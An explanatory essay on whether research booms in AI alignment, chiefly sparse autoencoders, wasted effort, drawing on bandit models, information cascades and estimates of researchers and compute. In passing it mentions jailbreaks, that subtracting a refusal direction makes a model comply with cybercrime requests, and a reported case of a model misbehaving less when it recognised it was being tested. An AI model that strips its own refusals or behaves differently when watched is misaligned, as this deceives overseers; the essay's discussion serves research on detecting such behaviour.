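# Did hype cycles in AI alignment research waste effort or explore methods efficiently?

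## What were the method booms in alignment research, and what would it mean for one to be wasted?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. The field is young and has no settled set of methods. Several times since 2017, a large share of its effort has moved to one new method within a year or two, in what can be called a method boom. In the best-documented case, researchers who study the inner workings of language models spent much of 2024 on a tool called the sparse autoencoder, and in March 2025 one of the leading teams announced that it was moving mostly to other work. Critics see these booms as wasteful bandwagons. Defenders reply that many researchers working on the same idea find out quickly whether it works, and produce useful tools even if it doesn't.

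### The methods, on one example

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help with a cybercrime and wraps the request in a jailbreak, which is text written to get past the model's refusals. The developer wants an automatic check that flags the prompt as harmful even if the model complies. A second language model could read every prompt, but that takes a lot of compute. Checking the first model's internals takes less.

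As a language model processes a prompt, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word or word fragment. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network works from its internal parts and computations. One of its most useful findings is that a concept often corresponds to a direction. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and texts that involve the concept tend to lie further along a particular line in that space. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said in 2025 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that this may not always hold but is an extremely valuable rule of thumb.

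A linear probe uses labels to find such a direction. The developer collects prompts already marked harmful or harmless, records the activations x for each, and fits weights w and an offset b so that σ(w·x + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, is near 1 for the harmful prompts and near 0 for the others. Checking a new prompt then takes one weighted sum. Each probe detects only the property that someone labelled. Probes are much older than mechanistic interpretability.

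A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The d's are the dictionary, commonly around 100,000 directions. Training keeps the sum close to x while pushing almost all of the coefficients f to zero for any one x. A researcher then reads the passages on which a given coefficient is large and guesses what they have in common. With luck, one entry turns out to mean "the user wants something dangerous", although nobody told the SAE to look for it. This takes luck because training rewards having few active entries, which is only a proxy for having meaningful ones. In Nanda's example, an SAE can activate one fewer entry on the word "elephant" by including "starts with E" in its entry for elephants. The activations are then sparser, but the SAE is left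 with an entry for words that start with E and are not "elephant", which isn't a concept anyone uses.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or subtracting one. Removing the direction associated with refusal tends to make a model comply with the cybercrime request it would otherwise have declined. In Golden Gate Claude, a public demonstration in 2024, the AI company Anthropic instead strengthened a direction that an SAE had found for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the chatbot mentioned the bridge in almost every answer.

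A good score on any of this means little without a comparison. If an SAE-based detector caught 95 harmful prompts in 100 but a probe caught 99, the detector would be no improvement. The probe is a baseline, a simpler or older method that a new method must beat to show that it adds something. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a cruder baseline, SAEs whose directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. These scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for properly trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 when used for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 when used to edit a model's behaviour. The researchers conclude that such scores don't establish that an SAE has learned anything meaningful. The result also weakens the case for SAEs, which rested in good part on those scores.

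Detecting harmful prompts is also a proxy task, meaning a measurable task on today's models chosen because success would be evidence of progress toward the real goal. Here, the real goal is noticing dangerous intentions or deception around future systems. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, proposes a test for a good proxy task: would success on it change your mind about whether you had made progress? Optimizing too hard for the proxy makes it a poor measure of progress. For example, a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score very well on its benchmark but miss every strategic lie.

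### The booms

Four episodes come up most often in the argument.

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), from 2017. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to imitate the ratings, and further training pushes the first model toward outputs that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, describes his early work on it at OpenAI as a basic step that would make harder schemes possible. RLHF became the main way of finishing large language models before release, but Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, concluded that some of its limits are fundamental, among them that people cannot judge performance on difficult tasks well.
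- Contrast-consistent search, from December 2022. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a direction along which a statement and its negation receive opposite truth values, in the hope of reading off what a model knows even when its output is false. A year later Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary yes-or-no features satisfy that condition equally well, and found in experiments that the method picks up whichever feature is most prominent.
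- Activation steering, from 2023. The hope was to correct behaviour directly, without retraining. It has settled into the role of a cheap tool for particular jobs, and *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists it beside probing as a lightweight way of working on concrete safety problems.
- SAEs, from 2023. Papers from two groups that year raised the hope of turning any activation into a readable list of concepts, and Nanda recalls "a bit of a craze" for most of 2024. His team now rates SAEs as powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, and as the weaker choice when one already knows what to look for.

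"Less important than hoped" fits these four methods unevenly. Contrast-consistent search came closest to being refuted. RLHF was an enormous practical success that lost standing only as an answer to the alignment problem, and Christiano had expected from the start that simple versions of it would run into trouble. Steering has arguably disappointed least. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model misbehaved in 0% of cases, largely because it recognised the tests. According to Google DeepMind, Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for that recognition, derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. Google DeepMind notes that the subtraction itself might have induced some of the misbehaviour, but doubts that this explains the result. Work also continued after excitement faded. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (October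 2026) proposes new ways of evaluating SAEs and cites a long series of variants.

Critics of the boom got their best quotation from researchers who were part of it. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Nanda's team reported that linear probes had beaten SAEs at detecting harmful prompts, and wrote that they "speculate that the field is over-invested in" SAEs. The same sentence begins "We do not think that SAEs are useless". A useful tool can still get too much of a field's attention. The team gave no count of people or money to support its speculation, and Nanda later told 80,000 Hours that he had written the post "slightly provocatively" to help attention shift.

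### Bandwagon or exploration

A critic can accuse SAE researchers of herding without claiming that SAEs were a bad idea. Herding means following others into a research topic further than one's own evidence supports. Interpretability was prone to it. Nanda describes the field as fascinating, easy to enter without much computing power, and unusually rich in flashy results from which people overgeneralise. Few admirers of Golden Gate Claude asked him whether a plain written instruction could have produced the same behaviour (he suspects not quite). Adrià Garriga-Alonso, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, attributes much of the method's popularity to Nanda's charisma and to the number of excitable young people he was mentoring. If many people joined for such reasons, the method's popularity was poor evidence that it was good, because most of them had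 not judged it independently. Researchers could have compared SAEs with probes the whole time. On this view, the useful part of the boom ended early, and the remaining effort went into refining a tool that nobody had shown to be needed. To support the accusation, a critic has to show that those who joined late had good evidence against joining, or could easily have got it.

Defenders of the booms start from the explore-exploit trade-off, the choice between learning about uncertain options and using the option that looks best now. In 2023 nobody knew whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could give a readable account of any given activation. If they could, much other interpretability work would have become easier. Testing them was useful whatever the result, because it had what is called value of information, the amount by which a test can be expected to improve later decisions.

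The best argument for having so many testers is that a single failure says little about a general-purpose tool, since the task may have suited it badly. Smith and colleagues called their own results disheartening but not enough on their own to change course. They changed course because other groups, working in parallel, had also found poor results on other forms of probing, on steering, and on unlearning (making a model lose dangerous knowledge). One team working through all of those in sequence would have taken much longer. On the exploration reading, then, concentrated testing settled a promising question within about two years and also showed how well simple probes work, which nobody had expected.

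Some defenders go further and reject the demand that researchers justify a direction in advance. A reader's reply to *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* argues that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would change. That is a decent argument for curiosity, but it doesn't justify many researchers studying the same topic at once. If anything, it favours spreading them across topics. A defender of booms has to show that concentrating researchers on one method produced an answer sooner or made it more reliable.

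People can herd out of a topic as easily as into it, which complicates the argument for both camps. Garriga-Alonso reports meeting people who now tell him that SAEs don't work and imply that he should do something else, which he thinks is an overcorrection. His case depends heavily on future improvements, and he admits that SAEs did nothing for his own research. But if some researchers left because others were leaving, their departure is weak evidence that the question was settled.

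### Four questions inside "wasted"

Much of the quarrel persists because one word covers at least four questions:

1. Was the bet reasonable when people made it?
2. Did they run the test well?
3. Did too many people join?
4. Did the boom displace something better?

Whether a bet was reasonable depends on what people knew when they made it, and judging it by its result is outcome bias. A one-in-ten chance of a tool that transforms a whole field may well justify a year of several teams' time, even though that year will look like a mistake nine times in ten. Nanda still thinks it was right to see how far the ambitious version of interpretability could go. Smith and colleagues add that the community's large investment made most sense if SAEs had a real prospect of being transformative, since a more modest prospect would have justified only a smaller effort.

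A method worth trying can still be tested badly. Google DeepMind admits to "significant tactical errors" in its 2024 SAE research, when it tracked how accurately and how sparsely SAEs rebuilt activations and paid too little attention to proxy tasks. Nobody could say how much accuracy was enough, or what a given improvement would let anyone do. An error like this wastes the time of the people who make it and also misleads outsiders deciding whether to join, who see the numbers going up and have no way to tell that they mean little.

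Crowding concerns the marginal researcher, the next person to join a line of work, who may contribute far less than the average. The first groups to train SAEs on language models found structure they had not expected. A later group with one more way of enforcing sparsity may have added almost nothing, even if the boom as a whole was worth a great deal. The over-investment remark is about crowding, so it does not contradict the statement next to it that SAEs are useful.

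Displacement is the value of what the same people and money would otherwise have produced. For the same piece of work, this can be close to nothing or very large, depending on who does it. Nanda says that lots of people now in interpretability, potentially including himself, would otherwise not be doing safety work at all. The rest of alignment research lost little when they took up interpretability. It lost more when an experienced researcher put aside a neglected problem to train SAEs.

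A boom can do well on some of these four questions and badly on others. Nanda thinks SAEs were worth betting on but that the field became too focused on them, and his team faults its own testing. In the comments under his essay, Christiano stands by the early work on RLHF but grants that one argument against its impact is better than the rest. The schemes he wanted to build on RLHF, such as debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. Researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on approaches that suited small models. By this argument, RLHF was a sensible bet made too early, and it displaced some other work. Another commenter in the same thread argues that RLHF made chatbots commercially viable and so drew billions of dollars into an AI race, though Christiano disputes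 the size of the effect. The four questions don't cover this charge, because research can be efficient and still cause harm.

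## When does it pay for many researchers to test one method at once?

Defending a boom as exploration means making a claim about the bandit problem, a standard mathematical problem named after "one-armed bandits", slang for slot machines. A gambler faces several slot machines, each with an unknown average payoff. She can learn a machine's average payoff only by playing it, and every play on a poor machine loses her what a better one would have paid. For a research field, the machines are methods and the plays are research projects. The philosopher Zollman (2025) notes in *Beliefs and Social Networks* that the problem is hard when the average payoffs are close together or payoffs vary a lot from play to play, and easy when one machine is plainly better.

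### Ten researchers and one uncertain method

Suppose a field must choose between an established method that is certain to be worth 25 and a new one that has a 20% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing. If nobody can test the new method first, the field should stay with the established one, because the new one is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20 on average.

Now give the field a perfect test. One time in five, the test shows that the new method works, and the field switches and gets 100. Otherwise it keeps its 25. On average it gets

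0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 25 = 40

The test raises the expected value from 25 to 40, so its value of information is 15. This gain comes entirely from the one case in five in which the result changes what researchers do. If they would do the same thing whatever the result, the test would have no value for this decision.

Real tests sometimes miss a method that works. Suppose a perfect test would be worth 15 units of effort, and each researcher uses 1 unit. Three researchers would recognise a working method 90% of the time and would never mistake a failure for a success, so their test is worth 13.5 and takes 3 units. Seven more researchers could make the test practically perfect, but they would add only 1.5 in value for 7 units of effort. A defender of the boom can therefore correctly say that the ten researchers together produce more than they use (15 against 10), while a critic can correctly say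 that the last seven do not (1.5 against 7).

If each researcher independently has the same chance of recognising a working method, the crowd becomes too large at the fourth researcher. That chance has to be about 54% for three researchers to have a 90% chance between them. The first researcher then adds about 8.0, the second 3.7, the third 1.7 and the fourth 0.8, which is less than the fourth costs.

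Higher stakes in alignment justify having more researchers test a method, but not in proportion. If the payoffs are ten times larger, at 1,000 and 250, and the cost of a researcher stays at 1, the efficient number only rises from three to six. This is because every three additional researchers remove nine-tenths of the remaining chance of missing a working method.

The late joiners in this example also had information that the early ones lacked. If the first three researchers found nothing, the chance that the method works has fallen from 20% to about 2.4%, and a perfect further test is worth about 1.8. If the first three reported a success, nobody needs another test, though people may want to develop the method. So a critic who accuses the last seven of herding can ask whether they looked at the first three results.

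The result of this calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the researchers err independently. If all ten groups judge the method by the same misleading score, they will tend to be wrong together, and ten groups will provide little more evidence than one. If the method might work on some tasks and fail on others, groups that test it on different tasks add more evidence than the calculation implies. This was roughly the situation with SAEs, which several groups tested on different tasks. A further problem is how to divide the remaining researchers among rival methods, which the philosopher Philip Kitcher treated as a division of cognitive labour.

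### What a crowd adds and what it wastes

The example ignores time, which is the best argument for concentrating researchers on one method. If a job takes nine researcher-years and divides perfectly, three people finish it in three years and nine people finish it in one, for the same total wages. If language models change so fast that the answer stays useful for only five years from the start of the work, nine people give the field four years to use it instead of two, which doubles the value of the test.

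Some alignment research does divide like this. One group can try a method for steering while another tries it for detecting harmful prompts, without either waiting for the other. Once somebody releases a set of trained SAEs, other researchers can run experiments on them without first training their own. And when several groups get the same result with their own code and data, it is less likely to be due to a bug or a quirk of one dataset.

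Agreement between groups can still mislead. In *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* (2018), Devezer, Nardin and colleagues simulated a community searching among 14 candidate statistical models for the one that generates its data. At each step, one scientist compares a proposed model with the current consensus on fresh data, and the better model becomes the consensus. Some scientists propose small changes to the consensus, some add interactions to it, some ignore it and propose any model, and others only rerun the previous comparison. They found that such a community may fail to settle on the true model even when its results are reproducible. Scientists who made bold proposals sped up discovery, and a mixture of strategies did best across several measures of success. Similarly, ten groups could all confirm that SAEs rebuild activations accurately without any of them asking whether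 that helps anyone detect lies.

Having many researchers test a method at once is less efficient when some steps must be done in order. For example, somebody must train a decent SAE on a model before anyone can compare it with a linear probe on that model. Suppose three of the nine researcher-years consist of such steps, which only one person at a time can do. Three people would then need five years, and nine would need three years and eight months. If the others wait during those steps, or repeat one another's experiments to keep busy, the field uses 33 researcher-years instead of 15 to get its answer sixteen months earlier. Adding people can also make a group less effective. In a review of research on group problem-solving, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) report in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* that the returns to adding members diminish and can even become negative, because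 coordination takes effort and individuals feel less accountable.

What is good for the field may not be good for each researcher. Zollman points out that exploration is a public good, because one person does the work of trying a doubtful option and everyone else learns from it. If the 15 from a perfect test were spread evenly over a field of a hundred people, each would gain 0.15, so nobody would give up 1 to run any part of the test. Researchers who follow their own interests therefore explore too little. A fashion that makes a risky method exciting can correct this, and without one the first three researchers in the example might never have tried the method. However, a fashion doesn't stop more researchers from joining after the third.

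### How sensible people form a herd

Bandwagons can form without vanity or stupidity. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, and separately Abhijit Banerjee, described what economists now call an informational cascade. In a cascade, people reasonably infer from others' choices that the others know something, and so stop acting on what they know themselves.

Zollman illustrates it with a bag of red and blue marbles. People take turns to draw three marbles privately and then announce which colour they think is more common in the bag. They hear the earlier announcements but don't see the earlier draws. Suppose you are fourth, you have drawn two blue marbles and one red, and the three people before you have all said "red". The first of them must have drawn at least two reds, so your two draws together come to either three of each colour or four reds and two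 blues, which is enough to make you favour red. The second announcement adds a little evidence and the third adds almost none, because the third person would have said "red" after almost any draw. You say "red" too, and so does everyone after you.

Now suppose the first person drew two reds and a blue, and the next ninety-nine people each drew two blues and a red. Together they have drawn 199 blue marbles and 101 red ones. All hundred still announce "red", so the group ignores nearly all of its evidence even though each person reasons well.

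In laboratory versions of the game, groups waste information much as the theory predicts, though individuals don't always behave as it predicts. Some subjects trust their own draw when in theory they should follow the others, which gives later subjects new information. Subjects also don't realize that they should disregard announcements made late in a cascade, which adds to the waste. In principle, a private signal strong enough to outweigh everything that came before will break a cascade, but subjects in one experiment who received such a signal didn't always act on it.

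A newcomer to alignment research is in a similar position. She can see which methods other people have chosen, but she seldom sees how confident they were or why. The first few people's decisions to train SAEs gave her more evidence than the next fifty people's, if those fifty were influenced by the first few. Following them could still be reasonable, so a cascade is weak grounds for blaming individuals. Early joiners have good reason to publish their doubts and estimates, because a cascade depends on people seeing choices without the evidence behind them.

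### When a field shares evidence too quickly

Publishing the evidence doesn't remove every danger. Starting in 2007, Zollman studied simulated communities in which people see each other's actual results. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the set-up with doctors. An old drug is known to work in half of all cases, while a new drug works either slightly more or slightly less often. Each doctor starts with a random opinion about the new drug and prescribes whichever drug she thinks is better. She then revises her opinion by Bayes' rule, using her own results and those of the colleagues she talks to.

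Only prescribing the new drug produces new evidence, so if all the doctors abandon it when it is in fact better, they never discover their mistake. When every doctor sees everyone's results, one unlucky batch may put them all off the better drug. In a ring, where each doctor talks only to two neighbours, most never see that batch. They keep prescribing the new drug, and their later results can persuade the others to try it again. Zollman found that fully connected groups agreed sooner but were right less often than sparsely connected ones.

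The sparse group does better because its members keep working on different options for a while, which Zollman calls transient diversity. This diversity can also come from researchers who start with extreme opinions, according to Zollman (2009), *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*. But if a community has both little communication and stubborn members, the diversity lasts indefinitely and the members never agree. Zollman's historical example is research on peptic ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren received the Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that a bacterium is the main cause, but the bacterial hypothesis was older than their work. Zollman treats the episode as a case in which too many scientists thought alike.

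For alignment research, this matters mainly at the end of a boom. Interpretability researchers read one another's posts within days. If several groups abandon a method after the same batch of bad results, nobody may be left to discover that the batch was unrepresentative. The quick verdict that defenders count as a benefit of concentration could then be wrong.

The warning deserves much less weight, though, because the effect depends heavily on the model's settings. Zollman had given the two options success rates of 50% and 50.1%. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model at least 10,000 times for each of many other settings. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and it was gone at 52.5%. The ring also added little accuracy in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's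 original success rates, the fully connected group got the right answer in 99.12% of runs, after 20 rounds on average, while the ring got it every time but took 1,977 rounds.

Cutting communication therefore improved accuracy only when there were few researchers, small batches of data and almost equally good options. Alignment research arguably meets the first two conditions, since few groups are able to test a given method and their experiments are often small. The third condition makes the effect less worrying. When two options succeed 50% and 50.1% of the time, choosing the worse one means about one fewer success per thousand trials. That difference matters for a drug, but hardly anyone would notice it when choosing between research tools. Rosenstock and colleagues also argue that a field can protect itself without hiding data from its members, either by requiring more evidence before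 it drops an idea or by keeping some stubborn or curious researchers working on the option that looks worse.

### Conformity and apparent success

The doctors in these models care only about which drug works. Researchers also care about jobs, invitations and the good opinion of colleagues, and all of these are easier to get on a popular topic. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, added such a motive to the bandit model. An agent in their version values an option at

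expected success rate + k × (neighbours who chose it − neighbours who chose the other)

where k sets how much the agent cares about fitting in. They ran the model on randomly generated networks of ten agents, with success rates of 0.5 and 0.55 and five trials per agent in each round. With k at 0, 96% of communities settled correctly on the better option. With k at 0.1, the share in which everyone used the better option was 55%, close to a coin toss. In a further 44% everyone used the worse one, and the remainder split into camps.

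A k of 0.1 is a strong preference for conformity, since an agent then gives a majority of one among its neighbours four times as much weight as the real difference between the options. Conformity does more harm when there are more options. At a k of 0.5, communities with five options found the best one 19% of the time, about the same as picking at random. Without conformity, they found it more than 88% of the time. Conformity did less harm when the better option was much better.

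Weatherall and O'Connor also found communities where everyone used the worse option, though some members privately knew it was worse. They compare these members to Charles Maitland, an eighteenth-century physician who had overseen a successful variolation, an early form of inoculation against smallpox, but was reluctant to perform one in front of his British colleagues. A present-day counterpart would be a doctoral student who suspects that linear probes would be enough but trains SAEs because the interesting job openings mention them. She never runs the experiment that would test her suspicion, so nobody else gets evidence from it.

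In these simulations, Weatherall and O'Connor found that more conformity led to worse choices across most networks and settings. They regard this as their one robust result and treat their other findings as possibilities. When people can't share their data, copying the majority crudely pools what they know and can improve the group's answer. Strong conformity could also help in fully connected groups whose members experiment occasionally, because it slowed the group's move toward agreement.

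A researcher who resists pressure to conform may still build on whichever approach has had the best results so far. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) tested this policy in 2,301 simulations. Each simulation placed between 20 and 200 scientists in an artificial world with patches of regular structure surrounded by noise. The scientists ran experiments, fitted small neural networks to the results as their "theories", and copied parts of one another's theories. Louis and Dubova varied how strongly the scientists preferred to copy from theories that seemed successful. They measured how well each theory fitted the data its owner had collected and how well it fitted the world itself, which the scientists could not see.

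The scientists overrated their theories everywhere, and more so in more complex worlds. A strong preference for apparently successful theories improved the worst quarter of theories (a correlation of 0.36) and damaged the best quarter (−0.57), while the average barely changed. Communities with a strong preference discarded bad ideas efficiently but failed to find very good ones, because the predictions of theories within a community varied only about a quarter as much as in communities with a weak preference. Even in success-following communities that were good at telling which theories were truly better, the best quarter had a median error of about 88, against 68 in communities that copied without regard to success.

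Louis and Dubova then used an optimisation program to adjust the scientists' habits so that their theories would look as successful as possible. The resulting communities combined a strong preference for success with the most flexible theories, which are best able to fit noise. Compared with randomly configured communities, they ranked around the 81st percentile for apparent success and the 32nd for actual success.

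Of these models, this one applies most directly to the charge against SAE research, where for much of 2024 the visible signs of success were accuracy and sparsity scores of doubtful relevance. The likely damage depends on what the field needs. If one transformative tool would make up for many failures, following apparent success is a bad policy because missing the best ideas does a lot of harm. But the same policy may be right for a company that wants a tolerable detector next month, because it discards bad ideas quickly.

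### What the simulations leave out

Nobody can use these models to work out how many people should have worked on SAEs. Louis and Dubova concede that their results "may have little application to the real world", since outcomes depend heavily on features of the world and of scientists that nobody can measure precisely. All the scientists in each of their simulations also follow the same policy, whereas a real field contains both enthusiasts and contrarians. Rosenstock and colleagues think such models are most useful for identifying effects that might occur, which researchers then have to look for in real communities.

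The bandit models also assume that a slot machine's payout rate never changes, but a research method can improve because people work on it. If another two years of effort would have turned SAEs from a poor tool in 2024 into a good one, then treating each disappointing result as another draw from a fixed machine would lead people to give up too early. Simply dropping the assumption, however, would excuse a boom indefinitely, since any failure could then count as a stage on the way to success. The models also treat each option separately, whereas researchers testing SAEs also learned how good linear probes were.

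Rosenstock and colleagues note that a period of diversity is necessary for good results in all the models they discuss, even where restricting communication is pointless. Experiments with people suggest something similar. In studies that Hemmatian and colleagues review, densely connected groups do best on problems where every small improvement leads toward the best solution, while sparser groups do better on problems with many attractive dead ends. Partly connected groups are also better at inventions that combine separately developed lines of work. So the case for everybody working on one method is strongest when the test is clear and progress is easy to judge. It is weaker in fields like interpretability, where signs of progress are notoriously hard to judge.

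### How to tell exploration from herding

The size of a boom doesn't settle which kind it was, and neither does a disappointing end. The two readings do differ on matters that somebody could check:

| What to look at | If researchers were exploring | If researchers were herding |
|---|---|---|
| First comparisons with simple baselines | They appear early, while few people have joined | They appear after most people have joined |
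| Later projects | They cover new tasks, models or measures | They offer small variants, scored in the same way |
| Recruitment | It rises and falls with the results | It follows demonstrations, famous names and the number of people already there |
| Private expectations | Joiners' own estimates justify joining | Joiners are more doubtful than their choice of topic suggests |
| Departures | People leave after several independent results, and some stay on open questions | People leave together after one prominent announcement |
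| Rival methods | A few groups keep testing them | Almost everyone drops them |

A single boom may well include both useful exploration and herding. In the worked example, the first three researchers were exploring usefully and the last seven may have been following them, so when researchers joined matters more than how many did. Some of the signs are also ambiguous on their own. A late comparison with a baseline suggests herding only if researchers could have made it earlier, which they couldn't if the tools didn't exist yet. Even a rush of departures after one announcement may be reasonable if the announcement combined results from several groups. Researchers' private expectations would be the best evidence but are the hardest to get, because someone would have to ask for them before the results came in.

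## How much effort went into the booms?

Nobody recorded how much effort went into the booms, so estimates have to rely on surveys, technical papers and remarks in interviews. At its height, SAE research probably occupied 50 to 100 full-time researchers, roughly one in twenty of those doing technical AI safety research and about one in three of those in mechanistic interpretability. Their time almost certainly cost more than the computing power they used. Some of these figures could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

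### People

The most useful headcounts come from an annual survey by Arb Research, a consultancy. Its compilers sort public papers and posts into research agendas and estimate how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) work on each, counting two half-time researchers as one. They call the survey shallow, and they spent only about an hour on each entry for *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) and about two hours for *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*. Gavin, who signed the 2023 edition with only his first name, warned that it probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims.

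| Estimated FTEs | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding (mostly SAEs) | no separate entry | 10–50 | 50–100 |
| General mechanistic interpretability | about 80 | over 100 | 100–200 |
| RLHF and similar training | about 1,000 | over 1,000 | over 500 |

The SAE row rises from 10–50 in 2024 to 50–100 in 2025, even though Nanda places the craze in 2024 and his team announced its retreat in March 2025. Some of the rise may come from a more thorough search, since for 2025 the compilers went through every alignment paper on the main preprint server. Papers also come out some time after the research they report, so many of those published in 2025 describe work from 2024. For both reasons, 50–100 is probably a better estimate of the peak than 10–50.

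Individual team sizes make that plausible. Anthropic (2024) put its interpretability team at 17 people in April 2024, after hiring ten in 2023, and described this as a significant fraction of all such positions. Google DeepMind's largest SAE project that year had ten authors. If all 27 people had worked only on SAEs, which is unlikely, they would make up half of the lower figure, before counting OpenAI, universities and trainees.

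The share of the field this represents depends on how one defines the field. The 2025 ranges that Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety gives for each agenda add up to roughly 800 to 2,200 FTEs, excluding evaluations and RLHF-style training. The same edition lists 44 papers and posts under sparse coding, more than under any other agenda except attacks on current models.

| SAE work as a share of | People | Papers and posts |
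|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research, without evaluations and RLHF-style training | about 5% (2–12%) | 8% |
| All interpretability | about 11% (6–23%) | 22% |
| SAEs plus reverse engineering of networks | about 33% (20–50%) | 57% |

The central figures for people use the midpoint of every range. The lower bounds combine the lowest SAE estimate with the highest estimate for everything else, and the upper bounds do the opposite. Several agendas have no FTE estimate, which makes the SAE share look too large. Others overlap, so the compilers may have counted some people twice, which would make the share look too small.

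The charge of over-investment is therefore plausible for mechanistic interpretability but weak for alignment research as a whole. People inside the subfield understandably had the impression that everyone was working on SAEs. In a 2024 round-up of practitioners' views, *How the AI safety technical landscape has changed in the last year*, Nanda said that many of the top teams were focused on them. Nottingham, in *Pick your contrarianism at the right level of abstraction*, recalls a 2024 cohort at ARENA, a training course for alignment researchers, where SAEs seemed the most popular topic within the most popular field. Nottingham stayed out of interpretability because it didn't seem neglected. Gavin had already suggested in the 2023 edition, with low confidence, that mechanistic interpretability probably had enough people. At least some newcomers could have known that the field was already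 crowded.

The other booms varied widely in size. In 2023, contrast-consistent search shared an entry with activation steering, at about 15 FTEs in total. Even if all that effort had gone to contrast-consistent search, it would have been a small project for a large AI company. Steering and related work grew to between 20 and 100 FTEs by 2025.

RLHF had more than sixty times as many people as that shared entry, but it would be misleading to count most of them as part of an alignment boom. They work on the teams that finish commercial models before release, and their employers would need much of that work even if nobody worried about alignment. The 2023 edition describes this training as "not really an agenda", and the 2025 edition gives its figure of over 500 only "in some sense". The number appears to halve between 2024 and 2025, but this is more likely due to a different guess than to many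 people leaving. These surveys also start too late to show how many people worked on RLHF when it was still a speculative research project at a few alignment teams.

### Computing power

Computing use is best documented for Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 language models and released publicly. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 SAEs, which cover every layer of the two smaller models and contain over 30 million directions in total. The researchers trained each SAE on between 4 and 16 billion tokens, which are words or word fragments. They also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations (a little over 20 million gigabytes) to disk so that they didn't have to run the language model again for every new SAE. Storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as regenerating them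 once.

Accounts of the computation disagree. Lieberum and colleagues put it at "over 20%" of what it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. Nanda, a co-author, later told 80,000 Hours that it was about as much as GPT-3. Google DeepMind (2024) put it at about 15% of the training computation of Gemma 2 9B. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations, and a fifth of that is 6.3 × 10²². Gemma 2 9B, with 9 billion parameters and 8 trillion tokens, took about 4.3 × 10²³, and 15% of that is 6.5 × 10²². The two written figures agree closely, so they are safer to use than Nanda's spoken one. Nanda may have been including failed runs and experiments, or speaking loosely.

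Training a linear probe takes very little computation by comparison. Suppose a developer trains one on Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model in the collection, using 10,000 labelled prompts of 200 tokens each. Nearly all the computation goes into running the model over those 2 million tokens, rather than fitting the probe's 2,304 weights. The training data, one list of activations per prompt, takes up about 90 megabytes. The smallest Gemma Scope SAEs for the same model were trained on 4 billion tokens, so training one from scratch takes about 2,000 times as much computation as training the probe, and the whole collection took as much as training six million probes.

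However, it also yielded 30 million directions. Per direction, SAEs took about a fifth as much effort as probes, even before counting the work of labelling prompts. Lieberum and colleagues note that many of the directions probably overlap. SAEs are efficient for a researcher who doesn't know what she is looking for, but one who only wants to detect harmful prompts needs a single direction, which may not be among the 30 million.

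The computing cost of Lieberum and colleagues' SAEs was modest. They trained most of them on an older Google chip, the TPU v3, and their reported speed implies somewhat under 300,000 chip-hours for the whole project. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that is a little over half a million dollars, or nearly $3 million if Nanda's larger figure is right. The boom as a whole used more computing. Nanda says that Anthropic and OpenAI scaled their SAEs even further in some of their papers.

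### Money

The 2024 survey lists the funders of SAE research as "everyone, roughly" and gives the amount for 2023 and 2024 as "Millions?". It gives much more exact sums for smaller agendas: $74,000 for Simplex, a group of at most ten people studying how models track the state of the world; $700,050 for Timaeus, which studies how structure forms during training; and $2,642,273 for the six-person interpretability team at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory. Small groups depend on grants, which funders often announce, while much of the money for SAEs went into salaries at companies that don't publish their spending by research topic. The survey records no grant or prize tied to SAEs alone.

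As a crude estimate from headcounts, 50 to 100 full-time researchers cost $10 million to $20 million a year if each costs $200,000. Staff at the leading companies cost much more and students much less, so the total could easily be off by half in either direction. It is still several times the likely computing bill for Gemma Scope, so the case that the boom was wasteful depends mainly on how people spent their time.

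### Why a paper is a poor unit of effort

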